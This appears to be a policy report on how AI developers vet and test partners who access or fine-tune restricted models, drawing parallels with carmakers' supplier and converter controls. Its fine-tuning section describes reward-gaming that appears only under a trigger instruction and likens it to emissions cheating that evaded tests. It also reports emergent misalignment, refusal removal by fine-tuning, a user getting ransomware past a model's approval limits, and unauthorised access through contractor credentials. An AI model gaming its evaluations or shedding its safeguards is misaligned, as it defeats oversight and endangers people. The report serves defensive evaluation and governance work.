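Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Through Glasswing, it gives selected organisations access to Mythos models to find and fix flaws in important software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are Glasswing partners. According to The Next Web, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of the model's skill at attacking software.

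Anthropic initially chose these organisations itself. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it described the recipients as a small number of trusted partners who would use the model for defensive cybersecurity, but *Redeploying Fable 5* doesn't explain how it picked them. After a US order in June led Anthropic to suspend the model, the government approved access for a set of American organisations on June 26, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on readmitting the others.

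The order behind the suspension covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Vetting an organisation doesn't tell a developer the nationality of each employee who uses the model.

Security professionals outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) gives one applicant's account. Anthropic's filters blocked a question he asked while researching a programming tool, and the error message directed him to the application form. A few days later, Anthropic approved him for "dual-use cybersecurity activities", meaning work that could serve either defence or attack.

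The approval explicitly excluded writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but Helton found that the model would write it for him anyway. This suggests that approval unlocked more than Anthropic intended. A developer that can't hold approved users to the limits of their approval has to be much more certain of them beforehand. Helton also thought the verification process "wasn't exactly robust", but his experience is weak evidence of that, since he does appear to work in security and Anthropic may have been right to approve him.

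### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

Developers sometimes limit a general model to vetted organisations for a short time before releasing it more widely. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June 2026 at the US government's request and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

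Sobhan doesn't say who vetted the partners or what criteria they used. A staged release depends less on vetting than Glasswing does. By late November, customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards and without special approval. The early restriction gave OpenAI and the government time to find problems while few organisations had the model, but it didn't settle who could be trusted with it in the long run.

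### How outsiders reached Mythos

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence.

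Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. These statements do not confirm the leak, but the demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access.

The contractor was Anthropic's own supplier, so more careful selection of Glasswing partners wouldn't have prevented the unauthorized access. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, treats the case as ordinary vendor and contractor risk. The same thing could happen through a partner's contractor. A bank with access to a restricted model may hire a software contractor whose employees may be able to use the bank's account, although the developer has never heard of them.

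Background checks on contractors' staff would help only somewhat. OpenAI requires subcontractors for its professional services to check assigned staff against US sanctions and export-control lists and keep evidence of the checks. This screening can exclude people the government has already listed, but it is unlikely to catch an employee with a real job and a clean record who lets friends use a login.

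Monitoring for misuse might not have caught the group either. If its members avoided cybersecurity, as Bloomberg's source said, filters that look for attacks would have had little to flag. Anthropic would have needed to notice that the wrong people were using the account. OpenAI by default accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from registered network addresses, which makes a login shared by an employee of a partner or contractor harder to use from elsewhere.

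## What must be checked when a partner alters the model?

When a partner fine-tunes a model, the developer has to check the modified model as well as the partner's identity, purpose and security, because the model may no longer behave like the one the developer tested and released. Even an honest and competent partner can weaken a model's safeguards without noticing.

### What fine-tuning does

The partner starts with a finished model and a file of examples, each pairing a request with the answer the partner wants. A training program measures how likely the model is to give that answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more likely. It repeats this for every example, often thousands of them. The model uses many of the same weights for other tasks, so these adjustments can change how it handles those too, and the ordinary procedure doesn't check whether the model still refuses dangerous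 requests.

A partner's training can easily disturb a model's refusals because they also come from adjusting the weights, usually late in the developer's training. According to research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the weights. A partner's examples may contain no refusals, in which case they teach the model to start answering straight away.

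A modified model may stop refusing harmful requests even if it still recognises them as harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data suppressed refusals in models that process sound but left their ability to detect harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly attributes the problem in text models to damage in the mechanism that produces refusals.

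### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) provided early evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's interface, for less than $0.20. Training on commonly used harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, though less.

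An experiment in *SafeTune* (2026) is closer to what a real partner might do. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Before training, the model refused 87.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Afterwards it refused 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. Its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a partner that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

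The researchers then tried to repair the model. One method raised refusals on HarmBench to 60.0% but lowered them on another set of harmful requests, from 81.5% to 76.5%. A different method, applied at full strength, left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and ruined its medical score. A gentler repair restored much of the lost safety, but a developer would have had to test the model again to know which repair had worked.

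*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that even ordinary fine-tuning on school-level maths substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

Other safety properties can get worse. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures, including coping with contradictory information and treating demographic groups fairly.

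However, fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B scored on average 4.9 percentage points worse on safety than Meta's instruction-tuned version. One of the eight was Meta's own model from before instruction training, which is not really a fine-tune, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. Another of the eight scored 6.2 points better than Meta's version, and the models derived from Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety.

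The purpose of a modification also did not reliably predict how much damage it did. A Llama version altered to stop it refusing requests lost only 1.9 points, while one apparently tuned to call other software lost 5.7.

Most of these experiments used small open models, and developers may protect their largest hosted models better. Still, the effects vary too much for a developer to predict them from the partner's good intentions or the subject of its data.

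### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described a different problem, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code.

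Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described their comparison groups in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on insecure code that the user had asked for produced almost none. He also said the misaligned model still refused most harmful requests. A developer that tested only refusals could therefore have approved it.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in several model families, sometimes with harmless or unrelated training data. The measured rate depends on the data, the model and the training set-up, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how another partner's model would behave.

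A model may also misbehave only in particular circumstances. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples in which it gamed the criteria for judging its work. Each example began with an instruction to do so. When the researchers tested the model under the same instruction, 6.7% of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training.

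They then trained the model on a mixture in which 20% of the examples showed gaming and the rest paired an ordinary instruction with a clean answer. The gaming rate rose to 15.7% under the special instruction but was 4.5% under the ordinary one, so a test that used only ordinary instructions would have found very little gaming.

This matters for services such as Amazon's Nova Forge, which let customers mix their own data with the developer's. Examples that seem to have little effect alone may have more in the mixture. But the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the harmful data, and general-purpose data usually had much less effect. Clarke and colleagues also used two small language models and data constructed for the purpose. Their results are a reason to test the finished model under varied conditions, but they don't show that hidden misbehaviour is common in partners'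 models.

A developer also cannot rely on screening the training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass a screen and still make a model misaligned. The researchers did this work at Anthropic, which uses data screening as one of several defences.

### Modification can also add dangerous skills

Fine-tuning can raise risk even if every safeguard survives. Williams and colleagues note that a partner may also add capability, on purpose or by accident. Vetting a partner's purpose helps only with harm the partner intends. A security firm that trains a model to find flaws in its clients' software has an honest purpose, but a thief who gets into the firm's account will find that model more useful than the original.

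Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving models after their main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A partner may therefore be able to add a dangerous skill, at little cost, to a model that the developer released because it lacked that skill.

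They suggest that developers leave a safety margin, or "buffer", when assessing the original model, to allow for the improvements partners are likely to make. A developer could also require extra checks when a partner uses more than a set amount of compute. The EU also uses compute to decide which modifiers take on a developer's duties. A compute limit would catch large upgrades but miss changes as small as Qi's ten examples.

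There is little direct evidence of harm from modified models. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce" and suggested that it may be hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm. So the case for testing rests mainly on laboratory results. A developer should match the amount of testing to what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

### What an acceptance test should cover

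The developer should run the same harmful requests through the original and the altered model and compare their scores, since the original may also fail to refuse some requests. In *SafeTune*, the unaltered Llama model failed to refuse 13% of the HarmBench requests.

The developer should test more than refusals. Betley's results are a reason to include everyday questions far from the partner's field, and Clarke's results are a reason to test the model under both the instructions used in training and those used in the finished product. If the partner's data could add a dangerous skill, the developer should test for that too. A single success can be enough to show that a model has the skill, so a low success rate doesn't rule it out.

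The test must also check that the model still works. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose answers were so incoherent that safety verdicts on them were unreliable. A model that responds to a request for a bomb recipe with nonsense hasn't refused, and it may answer coherently when someone words the request differently.

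The developer and the partner can both contribute tests, since each knows things the other doesn't. The developer can supply tests of the general safeguards, while a medical partner can write better tests about drug doses. The developer should keep some of its test questions secret, or the partner could train the model to pass them.

### How much a clean result proves

If a developer tests an altered model in 300 conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This assumes the conversations are a random sample of how the model will be used.

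Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

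| Trials without a failure | Failure rates ruled out, with 95% confidence | Failures still possible in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above about 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | About 100 |

A few hundred trials are enough to detect a collapse like the one in *SafeTune*, but too few to measure rare failures well. A 1% failure rate would be terrible in a popular product if each failure meant telling a child where to find knives.

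The rule assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose a toymaker tests its toy with 30,000 short questions, but children talk to it for an hour at a time. The result wouldn't rule out failures that become more likely in long conversations, as they did with Alilo's rabbit. Similarly, a clean result from tests with polite adults is weak evidence of how the toy will respond to teenagers trying to provoke it. If the developer cares about a particular group or situation, it needs enough trials from that group or situation alone, since even a large set of trials may include few of them.

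The trials must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question give much less information than 300 different questions.

Scoring is another source of error. People can't easily read 30,000 conversations, so developers would probably use another model as the judge. If the judge misses half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 300 apparently clean trials rule out only rates above about 2%. The developer can estimate what share of failures the judge misses by having people check a sample of its verdicts.

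Repeated attempts make a pass even weaker evidence. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a partner submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is nearly two in three. The developer should therefore record every attempt and require a longer test after a failure.

Few developers could run 30,000 realistic conversations for every small change by every partner. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes work on forecasting rare behaviours from very limited test data, which might reduce the number of trials. These forecasts depend on assumptions about how rare failures relate to common ones, so they can't simply replace the larger test for a high-risk product. If the developer can see the traffic, it can also release the model to a few users first and monitor it.

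### Enforcing the test

With hosted fine-tuning, the partner never holds the altered weights, so the developer can keep the model switched off until it passes the test. The developer can also test each new version when the partner retrains the model. If researchers discover a new kind of failure, the developer can retest older versions and suspend those that fail.

Software can do much of this work. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that receives the original model, the altered model and the training data. The agent checks whether the altered model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful replies are convincing enough to be useful, and whether it responds harmfully to innocent requests. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. A developer could release low-scoring models automatically and have staff review the others,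 but it would first need to know how often the agent scores a dangerous model too low.

A developer that hosts the altered model can technically run these tests, but its contract may forbid it, as AWS's terms largely do for customised Nova models. A developer that wants to test every version should reserve the right to do so before the partner uploads any data, and agree with them on who may see the results.

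When a developer licenses its weights, it can test the version the partner submits, but the partner can retrain the model the next day. The developer can record a digital fingerprint of the approved file, and any change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint. To detect a change, though, someone has to check the file the partner is actually running. The licence therefore needs to require a new test after every change and allow audits, and it should make the partner report serious failures.

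Even a good licence works mainly through the threat of consequences. If the partner releases an untested version, the developer can end the licence, refuse to supply new models and sue, but it can't switch off the partner's copy. A partner with a valuable business to protect may take those threats seriously. Someone who steals the weights from the partner isn't bound by the licence, so the licence also has to set security requirements for the partner, such as limits on which employees can copy the weights.

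One safety advantage of licensing, Williams and colleagues point out, is that a partner with the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks of its changes than one that fine-tunes through an interface. For example, a hospital group with a strong technical team could examine the model's internal workings and test it on patient records that the group would never send to the developer. The developer would still depend on the hospital group to do this work and report the results honestly.

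Repairing a modified model's safety also depends on the partner. Han and Takahashi developed a small add-on that can restore some of the safety a fine-tuned model has lost, without retraining it. On the Llama models, it raised safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than the models had lost. On the Qwen models, gains in safety more often came with losses in general ability or willingness to answer harmless questions. A developer could send such an add-on to every licensee, but each licensee would have to install it and could later remove it.

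Openly downloadable models show some of what can happen to weights that leave a developer's control. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. People have downloaded some of them millions of times. Safety researchers use some of these models for legitimate work, but the original developers can't recall the copies that others misuse.

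## What do carmakers' controls on suppliers and converters teach?

Carmakers buy most of a car's parts from other companies and have decades of experience deciding which suppliers to trust. But they vet firms that sell to them, while an AI developer vets firms that buy from it. A carmaker can measure the parts it receives and refuse to pay for bad ones. A developer gives a partner access to its model, and the partner's finished product goes to someone else. The developer also loses revenue whenever it turns a partner away, whereas a carmaker that rejects one supplier can often buy from another.

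Carmakers have some customers who resemble the companies that modify and build on AI models. Ambulance builders and limousine makers, for example, buy vehicles, alter them and resell them. The rules for these converters are a closer parallel than the controls on suppliers, but some of the supplier controls are useful too.

### How carmakers approve a supplier

Many carmakers buy only from factories certified to IATF 16949, a quality management standard from the International Automotive Task Force, a group of carmakers and trade associations. An independent certification company audits each factory, looking mainly at how it is managed, including how managers investigate defects and check their own suppliers. After a major finding, the factory has 15 days to contain the problem and analyse its cause, according to Smithers' *IATF 16949 News*.

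The 2016 edition of the standard is still current, although new rules for the audits took effect in January 2025, according to Amtivo, a certification company. IATF France expects the next edition in mid-2027. A common complaint is that each carmaker adds its own requirements and suppliers struggle to keep track of them, so the drafters hope to move the shared requirements into the standard itself. An AI partner that uses models from three developers could also struggle to keep track of each developer's requirements.

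A certificate shows that a factory is generally well run, but not that it can make a particular part. To check whether it can, carmakers use two procedures from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade association.

Advanced Product Quality Planning (APQP), now in its third edition (2024), starts before the part exists. The supplier plans the work, designs the part and its manufacturing process, tests both, and then corrects problems in production. Along the way, its engineers list how the part could fail, how serious each failure would be and how they would notice it. They then write a control plan, which specifies what workers should measure, how often, and what they should do about a bad reading. An AI partner could do the same before building its product, and a developer could learn a lot about the partner's competence from the result.

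The Production Part Approval Process (PPAP) comes at the end. It is meant to determine whether the supplier understands the carmaker's requirements and can meet them consistently in a real production run, according to AIAG's *Production Part Approval Process (PPAP)* (fourth edition, 2006). The supplier has to make the parts at the promised speed, "not on a bench in ideal conditions" (Kaizen Institute, *PPAP*). OpenAI's old two-minute product videos were much closer to a bench demonstration than to a production run.

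Quality-One, a consultancy, counts 18 elements that a carmaker may ask a supplier for, such as drawings, test results and sample parts. One is the warrant, the supplier's written statement that the parts meet the requirements. The carmaker decides how much of the evidence it sees by choosing one of five submission levels.

| Level | What the supplier submits |
|---|---|
| 1 | The warrant |
| 2 | The warrant, sample parts and some of the supporting data |
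| 3 | The warrant, sample parts and all the supporting data |
| 4 | The warrant and whatever else the carmaker specifies |
| 5 | The warrant and sample parts, with all the data ready for the carmaker to review at the factory |

Level 3 is the default. At level 1, the supplier still has to do the work, but the carmaker accepts its statement that the work was done. German carmakers have a similar procedure, now in its seventh edition. The sixth edition dropped submission levels in 2020, according to the country's car industry association (VDA, 2025). The carmaker and supplier now agree on the scope, content and schedule instead. AI developers could use either system to ask more of a partner with a risky product than of one whose product summarises invoices.

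Suppliers must also seek approval again when they revise a part or significantly change how they make it. A licence for model weights needs the same rule.

### Why 300 parts prove more than 300 conversations

The trial run normally lasts one to eight hours and produces at least 300 consecutive parts. If inspectors only counted defects, 300 good parts would be weak evidence, because by the 3/n rule the true defect rate could still be about 1%.

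Suppliers get more from the run by measuring the parts. Suppose a shaft must be between 19.95 and 20.05 millimetres wide. The shafts in the trial average 20.00 millimetres, with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.01. Engineers divide the distance from the average to the nearer limit by three standard deviations:

0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.01) = about 1.67

That is roughly the score AIAG's manual sets as the target for a new process. At that score, the nearer limit is five standard deviations from the average. If the widths follow a bell curve and the process stays stable, fewer than one shaft in a million will fall outside the limits. The supplier can therefore estimate a very low failure rate without seeing a failure.

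Developers can't usually do this with a language model. A tester may record only whether the model told a child where to find knives, and even if each answer were given a graded score, the scores aren't known to follow a bell curve. A small change in wording can also produce a very different answer, whereas a small change in the steel usually changes a shaft only slightly. A test of 300 conversations would therefore lack the measurements that make the carmakers' 300-part run useful.

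### How Takata got past its customers

The Japanese company Takata was one of the world's largest suppliers of car safety equipment. Its airbag inflators could explode with too much force and spray metal at the people in the car. By January 2017 they had killed at least 16 people and injured more than 180, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion for hiding air bag defect* (2017). A grand jury had indicted three former executives, and prosecutors accused them of altering test reports that showed the inflators could rupture.

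Prosecutors said that Takata had falsified data to deceive the carmakers who bought its inflators (DW, *Takata pleads guilty in airbag scandal, fined $1 billion*, 2017). Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and the court imposed $1 billion in criminal penalties (U.S. Department of Justice, *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*).

The carmakers' controls failed here because they relied on Takata's own test results. More paperwork wouldn't have helped much, since a company willing to alter one report could alter others too. A carmaker had to test the inflators itself or send someone to watch Takata test them.

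Even honestly reported trial-run results might not have revealed the defect. The propellant in the inflators deteriorated over years of heat and humidity, and a production trial mostly tests new parts. AI products can also get worse after approval, for instance when a partner loosens a filter because customers complain about it.

A developer that licenses its weights and accepts the partner's own safety report is in much the same position as Takata's customers. It should run at least some of the tests itself, on the version the partner is using.

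### Do audits work?

Independent auditors may not solve this problem, because the supplier often chooses and pays them. In 2016 Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill published an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions, not product quality, at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier was paying, when they had visited the factory before, and when the audit team had less experience or training.

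These differences might partly reflect differences between the factories. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

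So audits can change what companies do if the auditor has no reason to please the company and expects someone to check the work. The experiment involved smokestack measurements, which a second person can repeat, but it will be harder to repeat a judgement about whether a chatbot is suitable for children.

There is less evidence that certification itself improves products. In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian companies certified to ISO 9001, the general quality standard on which IATF 16949 builds, with similar uncertified companies. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Customers may value the certificate, or better-run companies may be the ones that apply for it. The study did not measure defects. A developer could reasonably treat a certificate as a sign of good management, but it should still test the product.

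### Dividing the safety work between two firms

Carmakers and suppliers also need to agree who does what. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they do this in a development interface agreement. Each company names a person responsible for safety. The two companies list the safety tasks, assign each one to a company, and agree what information they will exchange and when.

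Companies need such an agreement because each may assume the other has done a task. A toymaker may think that the developer has tested long conversations with children, while the developer thinks that only the toymaker can test them. With an agreement, they would have to write one company's name beside that task. They would do the same for passing on complaints, which OpenAI didn't require of its partners when Snapchat built My AI. The agreement doesn't show that either company did its tasks well, so it can't replace testing.

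Another tool in ISO 26262 suits AI developers even better, because they usually build a model before they know what partners will use it for. A chipmaker may likewise design a chip for many possible cars without knowing whether it will control the brakes or the windows. ISO 26262 calls such a product a "safety element out of context". The chipmaker writes down what it assumes about the car, for example that another component will cut the power if the chip overheats, and designs the chip on that basis. The company that puts the chip in a car must then verify that each assumption is true of that car.

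For a language model in a talking toy, the assumptions might look like this:

| The developer assumes that | Before selling the toy, the toymaker must |
|---|---|
| The toy checks every reply with a filter made for young children before speaking it | Test the filter on real children's speech, including words the microphone mishears |
| No conversation lasts longer than 20 exchanges, the most the developer has tested | Show that the toy starts a new conversation after 20 |
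| The toymaker uses the version of the model that the developer tested, without further training | Record the version and repeat the tests after any update |
| A parent can read the conversations and report a bad one | Send a test complaint and check that a person answers it |

Suppose the toymaker wants children to be able to talk to the bear all afternoon. The second assumption is then false, so the toymaker can't sign the list until it shortens the conversations or someone tests the model in longer ones.

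Both tools have limits when AI developers borrow them. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from systems that malfunction, such as a sensor that sends the wrong signal, but a language model can give dangerous advice while its software and hardware work as designed. A developer also may not know which assumptions matter until a product fails, and the list depends on the buyer's honesty.

### Bosch's letter to Volkswagen

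A supplier that learns of misuse may do no more than warn against it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat American emissions tests on its diesel cars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen said to be warned years ago about illegal emissions tricks* (2015), the German newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* then reported that Volkswagen's internal investigation had found a 2007 letter in which Bosch, a parts supplier, warned the carmaker not to use the software in normal driving.

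In this case, Bosch was in a position like an AI developer's, because it had supplied software that a customer could adapt and the customer put it to a forbidden use. Bosch said publicly that each carmaker was responsible for how it calibrated Bosch's components and built them into its cars. OpenAI has said much the same about toymakers.

If the newspaper's account is right, Bosch identified the danger a year before Volkswagen began building the affected cars, but its warning letter did not prevent the fraud. The letter would have done more good if Bosch had also checked the finished cars and been willing to stop supplying the software.

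Later evidence suggests that Bosch was less innocent. According to DW's *Bosch implicated in VW cheating*, Bosch and Volkswagen agreed in February 2006 that only 35 chosen Volkswagen employees and contractors could access the "advanced software features" of the cheating device. Fortune (2016) reported that lawyers for car owners argued it was "inconceivable" that Bosch didn't know what the software was for. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for negligently failing to supervise its staff. On this reading, the warning letter is evidence that Bosch knew about the problem, and a developer that warns a partner but keeps supplying it could have its own letters used as evidence against it.

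Emissions regulators missed the cheating for years because they tested cars in a laboratory with a standard routine. The cars' software could detect the routine, keeping emissions low during the test and letting them rise on the road. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Clarke and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which gamed its criteria far more under one instruction than another, could pass an acceptance test in a similar way, even if nobody intended it to.

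### Vehicles that another company finishes

Truck makers often sell a chassis with a cab and nothing behind it. Another company adds the body, such as a refrigerated box, a crane or an ambulance. US law calls the chassis an incomplete vehicle and requires its manufacturer to supply a document with each one. The front page of Navistar's *Incomplete Vehicle Document* (2021) warns in capitals that the document must stay with the truck until someone certifies the truck as complete.

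The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vehicles Manufactured in Two or More Stages* (2005) requires the chassis maker to state the maximum weight of the finished vehicle, list the types of vehicle a buyer may appropriately build from the chassis, and make one of three statements about each safety standard that applies to those types. A developer could provide the same kind of information about a model that a company plans to build into a homework tutor.

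| Statement | Example for a truck | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: the finished vehicle will conform if nobody alters certain components | It will meet the windscreen wiper standard if nobody alters the wiper components | The model will refuse requests for weapons instructions as often as it did in testing, if the partner doesn't train it further |
| Type 2: it will conform under specific conditions | It will meet the air brake standard if it stays within its axle weight limits, its centre of gravity is no more than nine feet up and nobody alters the brakes | The tutor won't help pupils cheat in exams, within a measured error rate, if the partner keeps the developer's instructions and filter |
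| Type 3: the chassis maker can't tell | It makes no claim, because conformity depends on parts it hasn't supplied | The developer makes no claim about whether answers suit eight-year-olds, because that depends on the partner's instructions |

Type 3 statements may be the most useful for AI. Developers publish a lot about what their models do well in tests, and a partner may assume that a subject they don't mention isn't a problem. If developers had to address every standard, a partner that saw a Type 3 statement would know that it had to do the testing itself.

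The company that finishes the vehicle must make sure the vehicle meets the standards. If it stays within the chassis maker's conditions, it may rely on the chassis maker's certification for the parts that certification covers, an arrangement the Federal Register (2005) calls "pass-through certification". If it goes outside the conditions, it must find its own basis for certifying the result. This gives body builders a good reason not to alter parts such as the brakes. Developers could offer a similar bargain, with less testing for partners who keep the standard safeguards.

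The rules also cover longer chains. A company that alters the chassis before passing it on must include the original document and, if its changes have made any statement in it untrue, add a correction with its own name and address. By contrast, OpenAI could find no direct relationship with Alilo, whose rabbit supposedly ran on an OpenAI model. If each company in that chain had passed on a similar document, Alilo could have shown where the model came from and who had changed it.

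The document only provides information. The rules don't require the chassis maker to check whether the buyer can weld, or to refuse a buyer who can't. A careless body builder gets the same document as a careful one and may not read it. Ford had to deal with this problem in the 1980s.

### The ambulance fires

In the summer of 1987, Ford was recalling about 16,000 vans that other companies had converted into ambulances. Pressure was building up in the fuel tanks, and hot petrol sometimes sprayed out and caught fire. Ford blamed the converters, but consumer groups thought the vans themselves were at fault and wanted Ford to recall about 345,000 unconverted ones as well. The Christian Science Monitor's *HOT SPURTING GAS. Ford disputes need to expand its van recall* described the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had received.

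| | Ambulances (about 16,000) | Unconverted vans (about 345,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel spraying out | 234 | 75 |
| Fires | 22 | 16 |
| Injuries | 15 | 5 |

Ford said that a problem was 90 times more likely in an ambulance than in an unconverted van. These figures give a ratio of about 67 for spraying fuel and about 30 for fires. The ambulances were much more dangerous by any of these measures, but that doesn't show that the converters had done bad work. *Ford Engineering Analysis EA87019*, NHTSA's summary of its investigation, attributes the problem to heat collecting under the vehicles, usually while they idled or worked under extreme conditions. Ambulance crews often leave the engine running at an emergency, so the way they used the vehicles may explain part of the difference.

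That September, Ford told NHTSA that it would also recall 188,000 larger vans and chassis and fit them with part of the ambulance repair kit. Ford's original vehicle had evidently been part of the problem. An AI developer whose model causes harm in a partner's product will also be tempted to blame the partner, but it should first compare failure rates across partners' products.

Ford took six months to send notices to van owners, and by July 1988, ten months after it announced the recall, only 30% of the vans had been repaired. These figures come from *Ford Ambulance/Van Fuel-Fed Fires*, a chronology by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that had campaigned for the recall. A developer that has licensed its model's weights would depend on its partners to install a fix, much as Ford depended on owners to bring in their vans.

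### Ford's programme for converters

Ford's Qualified Vehicle Modifier (QVM) programme, which inspects and approves converters, appears to date from the time of the fires. Osage Ambulances, which builds ambulances on Ford chassis, has taken part since 1987. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the fires prompted the programme. Ford also put its conditions in writing. In the owner's manual for a 2000 van, it warns that using the vehicle as an ambulance without Ford's special preparation package could cause fires and voids the warranty.

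Ford added limousines in 1990. Matt Daus, a former head of New York City's taxi and limousine regulator, writes in Chauffeur Driven's *Regulatory Reform Discussions in the Wake of the N.Y. Limousine Crash* that several fatal accidents had led NHTSA to pressure Ford, General Motors and the limousine industry.

Ford's *QVM Program Qualification Requirements*, written for limousine builders in 2009, describes an approval process in three phases. A builder first submits paperwork that names its parent companies, anyone else with a substantial holding, and its senior managers, and shows that it can get at least $5 million of liability insurance. For every federal safety standard, the builder explains what the standard is for, what a vehicle must do to pass, and why its own design passes. If it thinks its conversion doesn't affect a standard, it has to explain why. A builder that didn't understand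 a standard would find these questions harder to answer than a request for the standard's title.

Ford shares the results of its own crash tests and analyses with applicants, who can use them as long as they follow its design guidelines. Few small limousine companies could afford to crash several cars, just as few toymakers could afford to test a language model the way its developer can.

Next, Ford inspects the factory and two trial vehicles. One is a finished example of the longest and heaviest version the builder plans to make. The other is partly built, so that inspectors can see the structure before the trim covers it. An AI developer might similarly test the most permissive settings the partner will offer and look at the instructions and filters behind the finished chatbot.

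A builder that passes signs a contract and spends a year on probation, with a review after six months. Ford must approve each of the builder's first 25 vehicles in writing before the builder releases it, and receives the buyer's name and contact details. Ford may then survey those buyers. This gives Ford some knowledge of the builder's customers early, when a new builder is most likely to make mistakes. AI developers mostly lack such knowledge of their customers' customers.

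Ford does not allow builders in its programme to have any connection with another factory that converts vehicles outside it. Without this rule, an owner could win Ford's approval for one factory and build whatever it liked in another. Similarly, a banned AI partner might reapply through a new company, and a developer that checked only the applicant's name would miss the connection.

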